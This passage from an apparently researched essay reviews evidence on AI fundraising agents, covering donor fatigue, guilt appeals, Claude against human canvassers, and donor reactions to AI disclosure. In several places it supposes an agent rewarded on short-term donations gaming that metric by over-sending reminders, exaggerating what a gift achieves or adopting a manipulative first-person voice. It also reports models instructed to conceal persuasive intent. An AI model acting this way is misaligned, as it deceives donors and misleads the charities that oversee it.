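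Each extra letter brought in €1.81 on average but reduced what the recipient gave in response to later letters by €1.21 over the next five months, so about two-thirds of the money was not extra. Donkers and colleagues put the remaining gain at €0.69, rather than the €0.60 that subtraction gives, because they estimated each figure separately. Either way, the gain exceeded the €0.51 cost of sending a letter and handling the payment, so the charities did get more by asking more often.

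The later losses fell on the charity that had sent the extra letter. This is fatigue towards one charity, and the Danish departures are another form of it. The €0.69 gain covers all five charities together, so overall giving did not fall, and donors were not just moving money among them. A rival's letter in the same week reduced the expected income from a charity's own letter by €0.10, from €2.41, but rivals' letters had no detectable effect over the following months. Donkers and colleagues reached the same conclusions in the version published in 2017. They could not see gifts to charities outside the five, which may have lost donations.

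Neither experiment measured emotional exhaustion, and the closest evidence is about irritation. Van Diepen, Donkers and Franses (2009), in *Does Irritation Induced by Charitable Direct Mailings Reduce Donations?*, surveyed people from the Dutch experiment three weeks after the extra letters went out. Of the 1,002 who answered, 81% were at least somewhat irritated by charity mail, and 15% chose the highest possible score on every question. Extra letters made people slightly more irritated, but irritated people did not give significantly less over the next four months, and did not plan to. Even on the most pessimistic reading, irritation cost the five charities less than half of what an extra letter raised immediately.

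This was a surprise because *Irritation Due to Direct Mailings from Charities* (2006), an earlier survey of 213 people by the same team, had found that irritation reduces annual donations. The later study deserves more weight because it varied the number of letters at random and used the charities' own records. It also suggests that annoyance at getting many letters is different from indifference to the people the letters are about.

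The Dutch researchers excluded anyone who had asked for fewer letters. They also excluded anyone who had recently given by direct debit, as Ruth used to, because the charities considered these donors too valuable to bother with extra mail. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about donors who were already tired of being asked, or about those a charity would most regret losing.

### When a reminder starts to lose money

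All the numbers in this example are invented. A charity emails a reminder to 10,000 donors at no cost. The reminder brings in 20 extra gifts of £30, or £600, but also leads 150 extra people to unsubscribe for good. Most of them would rarely have given again, but on average each would have given £2 a year more if they had stayed on the list.

In the first year the charity loses £300. The loss shrinks after that, because some of these people would have left anyway, say a fifth of those remaining each year. The charity also prefers money now to money later, so it discounts future income by 10% a year. If each year's loss falls at the end of the year, the account looks like this:

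| Time since the reminder | Loss for that year, in today's money | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | none | +£600 |
| 1 year | £273 | +£327 |
| 2 years | £198 | +£129 |
| 3 years | £144 | −£15 |
| 4 years | £105 | −£120 |
| In the long run | £1,000 in all | −£400 |

The total turns negative in the third year. The long-run result follows from a short formula:

net gain = G − (N × L) / (r + q)

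G is the money that comes in at once, N is the number of people who leave because of the reminder, and L is what each of them would have given in a year. The discount rate is r, and q is the share who would have left anyway each year. Here the formula gives £600 − (150 × £2) / (0.1 + 0.2), which is −£400. The charity breaks even if each lost subscriber would have given £1.20 a year. If they would have given less, the reminder raises more than it loses, even over the long run.

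That threshold is close to what the Danish data suggest. Damgaard and Gravert estimated the loss at 0.62 kroner a month for each person who unsubscribed, or about $1.35 a year, but with so much uncertainty that the true figure could be zero. Assuming the loss would last for the rest of the donor's life, they found that the charity's net gain per recipient was 1.18 kroner at a discount rate of 20% a year, but only 0.25 kroner at 2%. A charity that expects to need money in thirty years should therefore be more careful with reminders than one that needs it this month.

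The £600 may be an overestimate. If two-thirds of it replaced gifts that donors would have made a few months later, as in the Dutch experiment, the real gain would be £200, and the invented charity would be losing money before the first year ended. (The two losses may overlap a little, since some of the missing later gifts could come from people who had left.) But a soliciting agent judged by the gifts that arrive within a week of its messages would still be credited with £600 each time, which would give it an incentive to send more reminders.

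None of this includes the burden on the other people who read the reminder and gave nothing, which appears in the charity's accounts only if they leave.

### An audience that all charities share

A charity that emails its own donors too often bears much of the harm itself, but its share is much smaller if its messages teach people to ignore charities in general. Phillips argues that AI makes this wider harm likely. An appeal used to need a copywriter, a designer, a project manager and someone to approve it, so a medium-sized charity might send six emails a year. If the work costs almost nothing, that charity can send six a month, and so can every other charity. Phillips imagines a donor who goes from twenty charity emails a year to 250 and stops opening any of them. The first charities to send more would do well for a while, but those that followed would get nothing.

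Economists call this a tragedy of the commons. Each herder gains by adding a cow to a shared pasture, but all the herders lose grass. Here the pasture is donors' attention, which was already scarce before AI agents began asking for money. *The Hidden Costs of Reminders*, in Behavioral Scientist, describes a typical day with 20 to 30 digital reminders, from sources including a meditation app, a gym and colleagues. If Ruth starts deleting charity emails unread, a charity that sends only message A suffers as much as one that sends message C.

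The Dutch figures show how one charity's interests can differ from the sector's. Donkers and colleagues calculated that an extra letter was worth sending for one charity if it cost less than about €0.90. After counting what rivals lost that week, it was worth sending for the sector as a whole only if it cost less than about €0.65. Letters actually cost €0.51, so both calculations favoured sending more. But each additional letter is likely to bring in less than the one before. As volumes rise, another message will eventually earn a little for the charity that sends it but take more than that from the others. Postage and printing costs may stop a charity before it reaches that point, but they won't limit a charity whose agent sends messages for almost nothing.

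Email providers may make the problem worse. As Phillips points out, they filter out bulk mail that people delete quickly or mark as spam, whether or not an AI wrote it. Some charities may respond to falling open rates by sending even more email.

Phillips gives no data for the argument, and existing experiments support it only modestly. In the Netherlands, the effect of rivals' letters disappeared after a week, even though some donors received up to three times their usual mail that month. Irritation did not reduce giving. DanChurchAid moved to emailing about once a month during the two years after the first experiment, and its unsubscription rate fell steadily over that period, perhaps because the people who most disliked the emails had already left. Shoppers in Boston didn't avoid a bell-ringer who kept quiet, so many mild messages might do less harm than a few insistent ones.

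Agents could even reduce the number of requests. Damgaard and Gravert suggest that charities use past gifts to predict when each person is likely to give, and contact them only then. Someone who gives every December would hear from the charity only in December. An agent with Ruth's full record could do this easily, if its principal rewarded it for keeping donors as well as bringing in gifts.

Still, the Dutch experiment added at most five letters to the mail of households that typically received fewer than two charity letters a week, so we can't infer from it what happens when email volumes rise tenfold and stay there. A better test would have many charities send more messages to randomly chosen donors for a year or more, while researchers tracked what those donors gave to every charity, including those that hadn't increased their messages. If total giving held up and people went on opening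 the other charities' messages, Phillips's worry would look exaggerated. Rising income at the charities that use agents would not be enough to show this, because the first charities to send more appeals could gain even if the extra appeals made donors less responsive to all charities.

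## How well do AI systems raise money, and do they need guilt to do it?

If the charity forbade its agent to accuse donors of anything, Ruth could receive message A or message B but not message C, and the charity would probably lose little money. AI systems have raised real money by giving people facts about what a gift achieves. In one test, an AI that did this raised three times as much as professional fundraisers. But nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle the question, which is to compare guilt with other approaches in a live conversation about real gifts.

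### Claude against the canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm. They chose Save the Children as the charity because the firm knew it well, having raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

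The 2,888 participants, recruited online, each had a text conversation that typically lasted about ten minutes. Some talked to Claude and some to a canvasser, without knowing which. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated. Everyone then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). Most of Claude's lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with Claude, and the average gift among those who gave was 12.9 pence higher.

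Claude's instructions were to use impact information, so its side of the conversation should have resembled a long version of message A. The canvassers could argue however they liked. The experiment shows that an AI can raise money with impact information, but not that impact information is why it beat the canvassers. Claude may have won because it could write more. In the team's experiments on political attitudes, AI models wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while champion debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the team limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Claude had no such limits in the donation experiment, and an AI that made guilt appeals without them might also have beaten the canvassers.

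The canvassers also had to type, and they couldn't paste in prepared text or start a reply while waiting for the other person's message. The same canvassers might do much better on a doorstep, where DellaVigna and colleagues found that people have a real aversion to saying no. The researchers supplied the £1, and giving away 21 pence of a windfall is a much smaller step than restarting a £10 direct debit after losing hours at work.

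In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the team offered the participants another £1 and asked them again. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, and the gap between them had shrunk to 1.4 pence, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0. This matters little to a charity that wants one gift today, but one that wants Ruth's £10 every month needs her to stay convinced, or at least not to cancel her direct debit. Guilt's effect seems no more durable, since Peng and colleagues found that it had largely gone within weeks.

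### What people thought Claude was doing

The team asked participants to rate their conversation partner on 14 statements, two for each of seven ways of persuading people. These included anticipated regret and emotional activation, which means stirring feelings such as empathy and outrage. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all 14 statements, but these ratings don't necessarily show that it worked on people's emotions and fears of regret as well as giving them facts.

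The ratings don't show that, because they record how the conversation seemed to people afterwards. Someone who found a conversation convincing may agree with almost any statement about how convincing it was. Hackenburg and colleagues make this point, and the pattern of the ratings supports it. Claude's largest leads over the canvassers were for helping people make a concrete plan (15.0 points) and for leading them through a series of commitments (12.6 points), although its instructions covered neither. Impact information, the one approach it was told to use, came third, at 10.3 points. The canvassers may also have used plenty of facts, which would narrow that last lead, but then we can learn even less from the ratings about what Claude did differently.

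Someone would have to read the conversations and count the tactics to find out which ones Claude used. The team has published 24 example transcripts from its experiments. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that supported the work, doesn't allow the team to share the rest, partly because developers could use transcripts labeled with their results to train more persuasive models.

Guilt was not among the seven approaches on the questionnaire, so even perfectly accurate ratings wouldn't show whether people gave because they felt guilty.

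### Eight ways to get a signature

A few months earlier, the same group had compared persuasion strategies in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). AI models talked to British adults about real petitions, on subjects from child poverty to the treatment of pigs. Participants who agreed to sign had to enter their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, with 9,950 people, the models followed one of eight strategies, and a control group discussed a neutral topic.

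| Strategy | What the AI tried to do | Rise in signing (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| If-then plans | Settle when, where and how the person would act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how she would feel if she failed to act | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
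| Impact information | Show what individual actions achieve | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on her values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give facts and expert findings about the problem | 16.2 |

The average across all eight strategies was 19.7 points. Because the groups were about the same size, the four strategies without exact figures in the table must have averaged about 19. The results for emotional activation and anticipated regret must each have been within 4.4 points of the result for impact information. With about 1,000 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of around 4 points between two equally effective strategies. So this experiment gives a charity no clear reason to prefer emotion or regret to facts about impact.

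None of the eight is a guilt appeal in the sense of telling people that they have fallen short. Anticipated regret comes closest, but it concerns a failure that hasn't happened yet. Commitment escalation could also lead to guilt, because it gets a person to state a standard that she would violate by refusing. An agent could ask Ruth whether she thinks any child should start school hungry, and then whether she is willing to do something about it. If she says yes to both, refusing a request for £10 would feel like going back on her word. Some participants may have felt guilty for this sort of reason, but the experiment didn't measure guilt.

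The combined strategy, which was free to use every tactic, beat the best single one by 2.5 points. That gain is small and could also be due to chance. Still, a charity that lets an agent pick its own tactics shouldn't assume that the agent will stick to facts.

The researchers also instructed the models to hide that they were trying to persuade people, and told participants the truth only at the end. Ruth would know from the first message that the agent is asking for money. She might recognize a remark about how caring she is as a tactic, while the same remark could have worked on someone who thought she was just having a conversation. The effects in the table may therefore overstate what a charity could achieve openly, perhaps by different amounts for different strategies.

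In an exploratory analysis, the conversations mostly influenced people who already agreed with the petition. This makes sense, because a supporter who hasn't acted needs only a prompt, whereas an opponent would first have to change her mind. Ruth chose the breakfast clubs and paid for them for three years, so an agent doesn't have to convince her that hungry children matter. Reminding her what £10 does and giving her an easy way to restart might be enough. But supporters are also the people most likely to accept a charity's moral standard, so they are the easiest to make feel guilty.

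The same work casts doubt on how much charities can learn about donations from the many older experiments that tested guilt appeals on attitudes. The strategies that changed people's attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between attitude change and signatures was 0.18 across the eight strategies and 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, neither distinguishable from zero. Issue information was among the best strategies at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to sign.

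In the first experiment, with 8,000 people, AI conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points but donations by only 8 pence, or 4.9% of the bonus participants could give away. As a share of the bonus, Claude's later result was more than four times as large. That may be because Claude asked for a donation, while the earlier models mostly argued for a petition or described the organisation behind it. Claude was also a newer model and was raising money for a famous children's charity.

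### Appeals that people only read

Most charity appeals are one-way messages, like the social media posts tested in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026). In each of two experiments, Americans read six short posts from cancer research charities and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts. People trained in the behavioural sciences wrote the other half in the first experiment, which had 658 participants. In the second, which had 642, ordinary Americans competing for $10 prizes wrote them.

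In the first experiment, the average AI post attracted 14.2% of the bonus, against 12.7% for the average human post. In the second, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. The AI's advantage was therefore about a seventh of a cent per post in the first experiment and a little over a quarter of a cent in the second. Because every participant saw all six posts together, the experiments show which charities people favoured, but not whether AI writing made them more generous overall. If all six charities switched to AI, the advantage might disappear.

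Niu, Wang and colleagues did include a comparison with no letter in *AI helps until you say it does*. AI-written and human-written fundraising letters increased donations by similar amounts, as long as readers didn't know that AI was involved. Neither team compared AI with professional fundraising copywriters, so an agency's best letter might still raise more.

Caffier and colleagues found that the AI posts, which outperformed the human posts, contained more positive language and more moral language, with no significant difference in negative tone. A word count can't rule out guilt, since "every child deserves our help" is both positive and moral and might still make a reader uncomfortable about not giving. But the model was allowed to use emotionally engaging language, and it wrote mostly upbeat posts.

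Some of the posts were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity. Tailoring didn't significantly raise donations above those for generic posts in the first experiment, but in the second it raised the share of the bonus donated from 11.1% to 13.7%. Posts tailored to the wrong kind of reader did worse than correctly tailored ones in both experiments, and readers found the AI's mismatched posts less persuasive than its generic ones. Guessing from Ruth's browsing that she has a baby is therefore commercially risky as well as presumptuous, because message D would probably do worse than a generic message if the guess were wrong. Participants had supplied their own details for the study, so we can't tell from these experiments how Ruth would react to a correct guess about something she had kept private.

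Emotional stories don't have to accuse anyone to raise money. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Science behind successful holiday fundraising stories* (2025) describes research on appeals for help with medical costs. AI models and people worked together to rewrite the stories with the emotions in different orders, and stories that moved from sadness to caring brought in more donations. The researcher, Liu, thinks a sad opening holds readers' attention and builds empathy, while a caring ending helps them identify with the person who needs help. Message B opens sadly but ends on a budget gap. By this reasoning, the agent might do better to end with a teacher who now eats breakfast with Callum, if that teacher exists.

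The narrator may also matter. In Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?*, people said they were more willing to donate when AI fundraisers used first-person stories and when human fundraisers used third-person ones. That would favour letting Callum tell his own story, provided the words are really his.

### Gloomy and emotional chatbots

Some researchers have varied a chatbot's emotional tone, which comes closer to varying guilt. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people each talk for three minutes to one of eight versions of a chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. Each version was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The researchers instructed the pessimistic versions to dwell on loss and death and never mention hope. Participants then said how much of a virtual €10 they would give.

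People trusted the pessimistic bots less, thought them less competent and felt worse after talking to them, yet tended to give them more. The difference in donations was small and of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05), and donations did not differ significantly across the eight versions. Whether the bot was emotional or rational made no significant difference, but that comparison is less clear because most people in a separate check did not recognise the pessimistic, rational bots as rational.

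Genç and colleagues suggest that pessimistic language may put people in a bad mood that makes them more compliant. Their data partly contradict this. Across the whole sample, people who felt better gave more, by €0.52 for each point on the mood scale, and so did people who trusted the bot more, by €0.97 per point. On those figures alone, the pessimistic bots should have raised less than the optimistic ones. Perhaps pessimism made the animals' need seem more urgent, and this outweighed the loss of trust. The small difference in donations may instead be due to chance. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a bot's optimism or pessimism affected trust but not donations.

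If the effect is real, it should worry charities more than reassure them. An agent that learned only from donations would become gloomier, and the charity would not notice the falling trust until it showed up in some other way. But a pessimistic appeal doesn't have to use guilt, since a bot can tell people that the animals are dying without suggesting that it is their fault.

Paid survey participants also have a reason to stay until the end, whereas visitors to a real charity's chatbot can leave at any time. Sanyal and Bhattacharya of George Mason University tested a Facebook Messenger chatbot for a women's health organisation in Minneapolis, randomly varying how emotional and how human it seemed. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, one version had a name and chatted, while another was more direct and robotic. Strongly emotional messages reportedly drove people away. Bhattacharya suggests in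 George Mason University's *Nonprofits are in trouble. Could more sensitive chatbots be the answer?* (2025) that human touches that help a shop's chatbot may seem creepy when the conversation depends on empathy. The test involved only one organisation, and people who close a chat window haven't necessarily decided against giving, but the result suggests a drawback of strong emotion that experiments with paid participants would tend to miss.

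### Does an agent need guilt?

An agent can raise money without making guilt appeals. Claude, instructed to give people facts about impact, raised more than professional fundraisers did. All eight strategies in the petition experiment worked, though none was designed to make people feel that they had fallen short.

Guilt may still have played a part. Someone who learns what her £1 could do for a child may feel uncomfortable about keeping it, which is existential guilt, and give for that reason. Message A could have this effect on Ruth. If impact information works partly this way, a charity that uses nothing else still benefits from some guilt, but that guilt comes from true facts Ruth can weigh for herself, not from an accusation.

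It is harder to say whether a guilt appeal would raise more. In the German experiment by Bechtoldt and colleagues, the guilt video raised gifts by about 5% of the money that students had to spend, but the difference was not statistically clear. Claude's conversations raised gifts by 21% of the money available. The comparison isn't fair, because a four-minute video can't answer questions and people may be freer with a £1 bonus than with €10 that they partly worked for. But nothing in it suggests that guilt works better than facts. In Peng and colleagues' review, appeals that blamed the reader had almost no effect on average. The eight petition strategies differed greatly in how they appealed to people's emotions, yet their results were all within 7.5 points of one another. It would be surprising if a ninth strategy, based on guilt, did far better.

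Guilt might matter more for getting people's attention. The participants in nearly all these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid, but Ruth can delete the agent's email unopened. Hackenburg and colleagues think that the main obstacle to persuading people with AI may be getting them to engage at all, rather than finding the right technique. A subject line such as "A child went hungry after you left" might make Ruth open an email she would have ignored if it had offered facts about breakfasts, but it might equally make her unsubscribe.

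Some organisations can also explain what a gift does more easily than others. A charity can say what 50p does for a child's breakfast, but a university raising money for its general fund has no such simple figure, and its agent may gain more from reminding graduates of what they owe. We can't tell from the Save the Children evidence how well an agent would do without guilt when a gift has no striking result to report.

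Impact information does not guarantee honesty either. In the experiments on political attitudes, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. The correlation between a persuader's share of false claims and the belief that it had lied was 0.05. If donors are no better at this, an agent judged by the donations it raises could learn to exaggerate what a gift achieves, and a ban on guilt appeals would not stop it. It could, for example, tell Ruth that a breakfast costs 20p.

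The missing experiment would not be very difficult to run. A charity with a long list of lapsed donors would have its agent contact them under its own name, say openly that it is an AI, and ask them to give their own money. The charity would randomly assign each donor to one of four kinds of conversation: a plain request, a request with impact information, a request with a guilt appeal, or a request with both. Comparing the second group with the fourth would show whether guilt adds anything once people have the facts, which is what a charity most needs to know. The agent's messages would need to be of similar length in every group. People who didn't know the study's purpose would read a sample of the conversations to check that the agent had followed its instructions.

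The guilt appeal would have to be true. Message C could not be used, because the charity does not know whether a child went without breakfast when Ruth's money stopped. The agent could say instead, "Your £10 paid for twenty breakfasts a month, and since you stopped we have had to find that money elsewhere." This still reminds Ruth of something she did and offers her a way to make up for it. It would probably arouse less guilt than a false accusation, so a weak result would not prove that harsher messages fail, but a charity should not test those on real donors.

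Besides gifts, the researchers would record how guilty, angry or manipulated people felt, how many asked for no further contact, and how much they gave to this and other charities over the following year. They would need about 2,800 donors in each group, or some 11,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size that Peng and colleagues found for behaviour. Scarlet, the Illinois university's agent, brought in gifts from about 4% of its list, and an effect of that size would raise this to about 5.6%. The sample would be too large for most single charities, but a company whose agents already write to donors for 200 organisations could manage it.

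## How do people respond when they know an AI is asking?

The people who gave to Save the Children after talking to Claude didn't know they were talking to an AI. Ruth will know she is talking to one if her charity is as open about its agent as the universities are about theirs. About a third of donors say in surveys that a charity's use of AI would make them less likely to give. In experiments, people usually intend to give less once they learn AI was involved. The few studies that measured actual donations had conflicting results.

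### What donors say

Chappell and Koshy (2026), in *Donor Perceptions of AI*, surveyed 1,020 American donors in September 2026. Of these, 32.3% said they would be less likely to give to a charity that announced it was using AI, and 11.0% said they would be more likely. The rest said it would make no difference or would depend on how the charity used AI.

Deception worried donors most. When they picked worrying uses of AI by charities from a list, 70.2% chose bots portrayed as humans, 36.1% chose support chatbots, and 32.0% chose AI-generated appeals or reports. An agent that identifies itself as an AI avoids the most common worry, but not the others. When donors could name up to three concerns about charities using AI, 64.1% included the lack of a human touch.

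Chappell and Koshy have put the same questions to a new sample of donors each year since 2024:

| Donors who | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are very familiar with AI | 31.6% | 41.7% | 49.7% |
| Would be less likely to give after an AI announcement | 31.4% | 32.2% | 32.3% |
| Would be more likely to give | 9.0% | 14.2% | 11.0% |
| Are uncomfortable with AI-personalised appeals | 39.8% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
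| Call transparency about AI very important | 69.4% | 69.2% | 77.0% |

Donors have become much more familiar with AI without becoming more willing to give to charities that use it. Each sample had about 1,000 people, so chance could move most figures by about 4 points from one year to the next. By that measure, reluctance to give has stayed flat, while the rise in demand for transparency is probably real. The 2024 sample was older than the other two, but familiarity also rose eight points between 2025 and 2026, when the samples were nearly the same in age.

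The survey also asked donors to rank five safeguards, including human review, audits and a public explanation, alongside the answer "nothing would make me comfortable". In 2026, 21.0% ranked that answer first and 42% ranked it last. Only 3% had ticked it in 2025, when it was part of a checklist. Chappell and Koshy think the donors who ranked it first have made up their minds. That may be so, but someone who is lukewarm about all the safeguards might also rank "nothing" first and still be open to persuasion.

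Chappell and Koshy paid for the study themselves, and Fundraising.AI distributed it. Chappell is not neutral about soliciting agents, and argues in *Counterfeit Generosity* that AI already persuades better than people do and that its lead grows as it learns more about the person it is talking to. The figures may still be right, but a phrase like "bots portrayed as humans" invites people to worry. A survey question described in Give.org's *Wise Giving Wednesday* has a similar problem. In that survey, 55% of people said they would be discouraged from giving by an appeal with AI-generated images if they knew that no staff member had checked it for accuracy. Some of them may have minded the lack of checking more than the AI.

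### Suspicion of the charity's motives

Zhao, Zhou and Chen's *AI's Hidden Price*, published in the Journal of Business Ethics in 2026, helps to explain why donors object. The fundraising scholar Russell James summarises it in MarketSmart's *1 Fundraising finding*. In the first test, a note saying that AI had generated the image in a charity's Facebook appeal cut clicks by about 25%. In later experiments, people gave or intended to give less when they learned that a charity had used AI to write its appeal, or even for routine work such as targeting donors. They saw the charity as less sincere and more interested in hitting financial targets than in helping people.

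The effect disappeared when the charity explained that it used AI "to reduce costs and provide more help for children". In the last experiment, people could pay whatever they liked for a canvas bag, and the money went to a children's charity. Disclosing AI use reduced donations when the charity offered the bag, but not when a company did. James compares the charity to a friend who gets AI to write to you, which is disappointing in a way that a company's automated email is not.

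*Mitigating the Negative Effect of AI Disclosure on Donation Behavior* (2026), a set of four studies from Jinan University in China, also found that people were less willing to donate when they learned that AI, rather than a person, had done the design work. This was because they were more likely to suspect manipulation. The effect was weaker when people were told that AI reduced overheads.

So Ruth's charity might add, "I'm an AI agent. The charity uses me so that it can spend more on breakfasts." The explanation has to be true, though, and a small charity that pays $25,000 a year for an agent may not save anything.

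Research on chatbots that ask for money predates today's AI agents. In *How Human–Chatbot Interaction Impairs Charitable Giving*, Zhou, Fei and colleagues (2022) found that dealing with a chatbot instead of a person made people judge moral questions more by consequences and less by duty, which reduced their donations. A chatty, sociable style weakened the effect. The chatbots of that time were far less capable, and two of the three studies used imagined scenarios. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Claude's success, because people who care about consequences should be pleased to hear what their money achieves.

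*When AI Chatbots Ask for Donations* (2025), a later set of four studies, may resolve this. It found that people considered a chatbot less credible than a human when it talked about a charity's values and mission. Concrete details about how the charity would use the money made people trust the chatbot more and made them more willing to donate. When a human was asking, it made no significant difference whether the message was abstract or concrete. The researchers attribute these results to people's doubt that a program can understand values. If that is right, disclosing that an AI is asking should weaken message A, which gives a price per breakfast, less than it would weaken an appeal about every child's right to a fair start.

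Knowing that an AI is asking may weaken guilt appeals more than factual ones. Baek, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation*, describe an earlier study by Arango, Singaraju and Niininen of charity advertisements. People who knew that AI had generated an advertisement intended to give less, apparently because they felt less empathy and expected to feel less guilty about refusing. If so, a charity that discloses that its agent is an AI has less to gain from guilt appeals than older experiments with human-written messages suggest.

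Baek and colleagues found that disclosure made advertisements less credible. In their first experiment, 226 Americans saw a charity advertisement with an AI-generated picture of someone in need. Those who read that AI had made it rated its credibility at 3.56 out of 7, compared with 4.19 among those who saw no notice. This finding may not apply to message A, because viewers who see a label on a picture learn that the person in it may not exist, while a label on message A doesn't change the price of a breakfast.

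Hiding the use of AI can also backfire. GB News' *Charities 'damaging public trust' relying on artificial intelligence* reports on a University of East Anglia study of AI-generated images in charity campaigns. Charities had clearly labelled about 85% of the images and still faced criticism. When the label was missing or unclear, commenters tried to work out whether the pictures were real instead of discussing the charity's work.

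### What people give

In an experiment by Niu and colleagues, disclosing the use of AI eliminated the benefit of a fundraising letter even when a person had written it and AI had only edited it. A charity may therefore not be able to avoid this effect by having its staff write the first draft.

Baek and colleagues also measured donations, but their result is unreliable. They asked 180 people how much of a possible $2 bonus they would give to the conservation charity WWF. People who read that AI had generated the picture in its advertisement offered $1.20 on average, and those who read that a professional wildlife photographer had made it offered $1.61. The paper reports standard deviations of $1.32 and $1.35, which are impossible because answers between $0 and $2 can't have a standard deviation much above $1.

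The evidence involving the largest sums comes from Kickstarter, a website where people fund creative projects. In August 2023, it began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared projects that used AI with other projects before and after the change. They estimate that the rule cut the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. If the public was turning against AI in creative work at the same time, these estimates would include some of that effect. In Wang and Liang's follow-up experiments, people were less willing to pledge when a project used more AI, partly because they thought the creator less competent. This may not apply to charity donors, because backers usually expect a product in return, while donors may have no reason to care whether a charity's staff write well.

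When creators disclosed their use of AI, specific and sincere statements reduced the damage, while very upbeat ones increased it because readers suspected the creators of misleading them. A charity should therefore introduce its agent plainly, without expressing excitement about having one.

Agents that disclose they are AI do raise money, as Scarlet does for the Illinois Institute of Technology. But the university didn't send the same messages under a human name, so we can't tell how many gifts it lost by disclosing that Scarlet is an AI.

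Some of that loss might be good for donors. If people give at the door partly because refusing a person is unpleasant, they may find it easier to refuse a machine, and the charity would lose the gifts that people resented making. Dadic (2025), in *Donations in the digital age*, has registered an experiment that could test this. It examines how human-machine interaction affects donations and whether concern for one's image plays a part.

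### A machine that says "I"

The experiment most favourable to disclosed AI comes from Thomas Talhelm of the University of Chicago and colleagues in China. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers* (2025) reports three studies of who tells a story and how. According to Chicago Booth, 345 people in the first study read an appeal for a fictional girl with a serious illness. It came from either an AI or a human fundraiser, was in either the first or the third person, and made clear when it was AI-generated. Each reader had 100 tokens to keep or give away, which the researchers later converted into money. These are the average gifts:

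| Fundraiser | First person ("I") | Third person ("she") |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 69.8 | 44.8 |
| Human | 50.2 | 74.7 |

The human fundraiser did better telling the girl's story in the third person, while the AI did better telling it in the first person. Averaged over both styles, the AI raised only about 5 tokens less than the human. Talhelm had expected a first-person AI to seem strange. He suggests that a first-person story feels intimate, but that people suspect a human telling one has an interest in the money, and don't suspect a machine in the same way. Participants did rate the human fundraisers as more manipulative than the AI, even when the appeals were identical. The Jinan University studies found the opposite, so we can't assume that people generally trust a machine's motives more.

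In the second study, 355 people read an appeal to help a student who had lost her parents. The pattern seemed to depend on how much sympathy readers felt, not on how credible they found the fundraiser. In the third study, with 663 people, the pattern disappeared when the appeal was for an anonymous group instead of a particular person.

The effect in the first study is suspiciously large. Changing "she" to "I" raised gifts to the AI by 25 tokens, or about one standard deviation if the groups were the same size. That is roughly five times the average effect of a guilt appeal in Peng and colleagues' review. Somebody should repeat the experiment with a real charity before fundraisers rely on it.

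If the result holds up, charities that use AI agents face a conflict between raising money and being honest. Suppose Ruth's agent introduces itself as an AI and then writes, "I'm seven. Before the club opened, I came to school most mornings without having eaten." Neither claim is true of the agent. Message B avoids such claims by describing Callum in the third person, but it matches the combination that raised the least money in the experiment. Speaking as "we, the children" wouldn't solve the problem, because the advantage of the first person disappeared when there was no particular person to picture.

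The charity could instead have the agent quote Callum's own words, with his family's permission. Readers in the experiment may have taken the "I" to be the sick girl's, with the AI passing on her story, in which case a quotation should work about as well. If the effect depends on making the machine and the child hard to tell apart, a clearly marked quotation will weaken it. Token counts can't settle the moral question of whether a machine's "I" deceives people who know it is a machine.

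### Why a label often changes nothing

Labels seem to matter much less when the AI is arguing about policy. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI wrote it, some were told that a human expert did, and some saw no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Most people believed the labels, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion. The effects of the AI and human labels differed by about 1 point, though the data are consistent with a difference of up to 3 points.

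*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, mentions an experiment with a different result, in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested AI labels in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label. But 98% to 99% of people in every group realised they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information.

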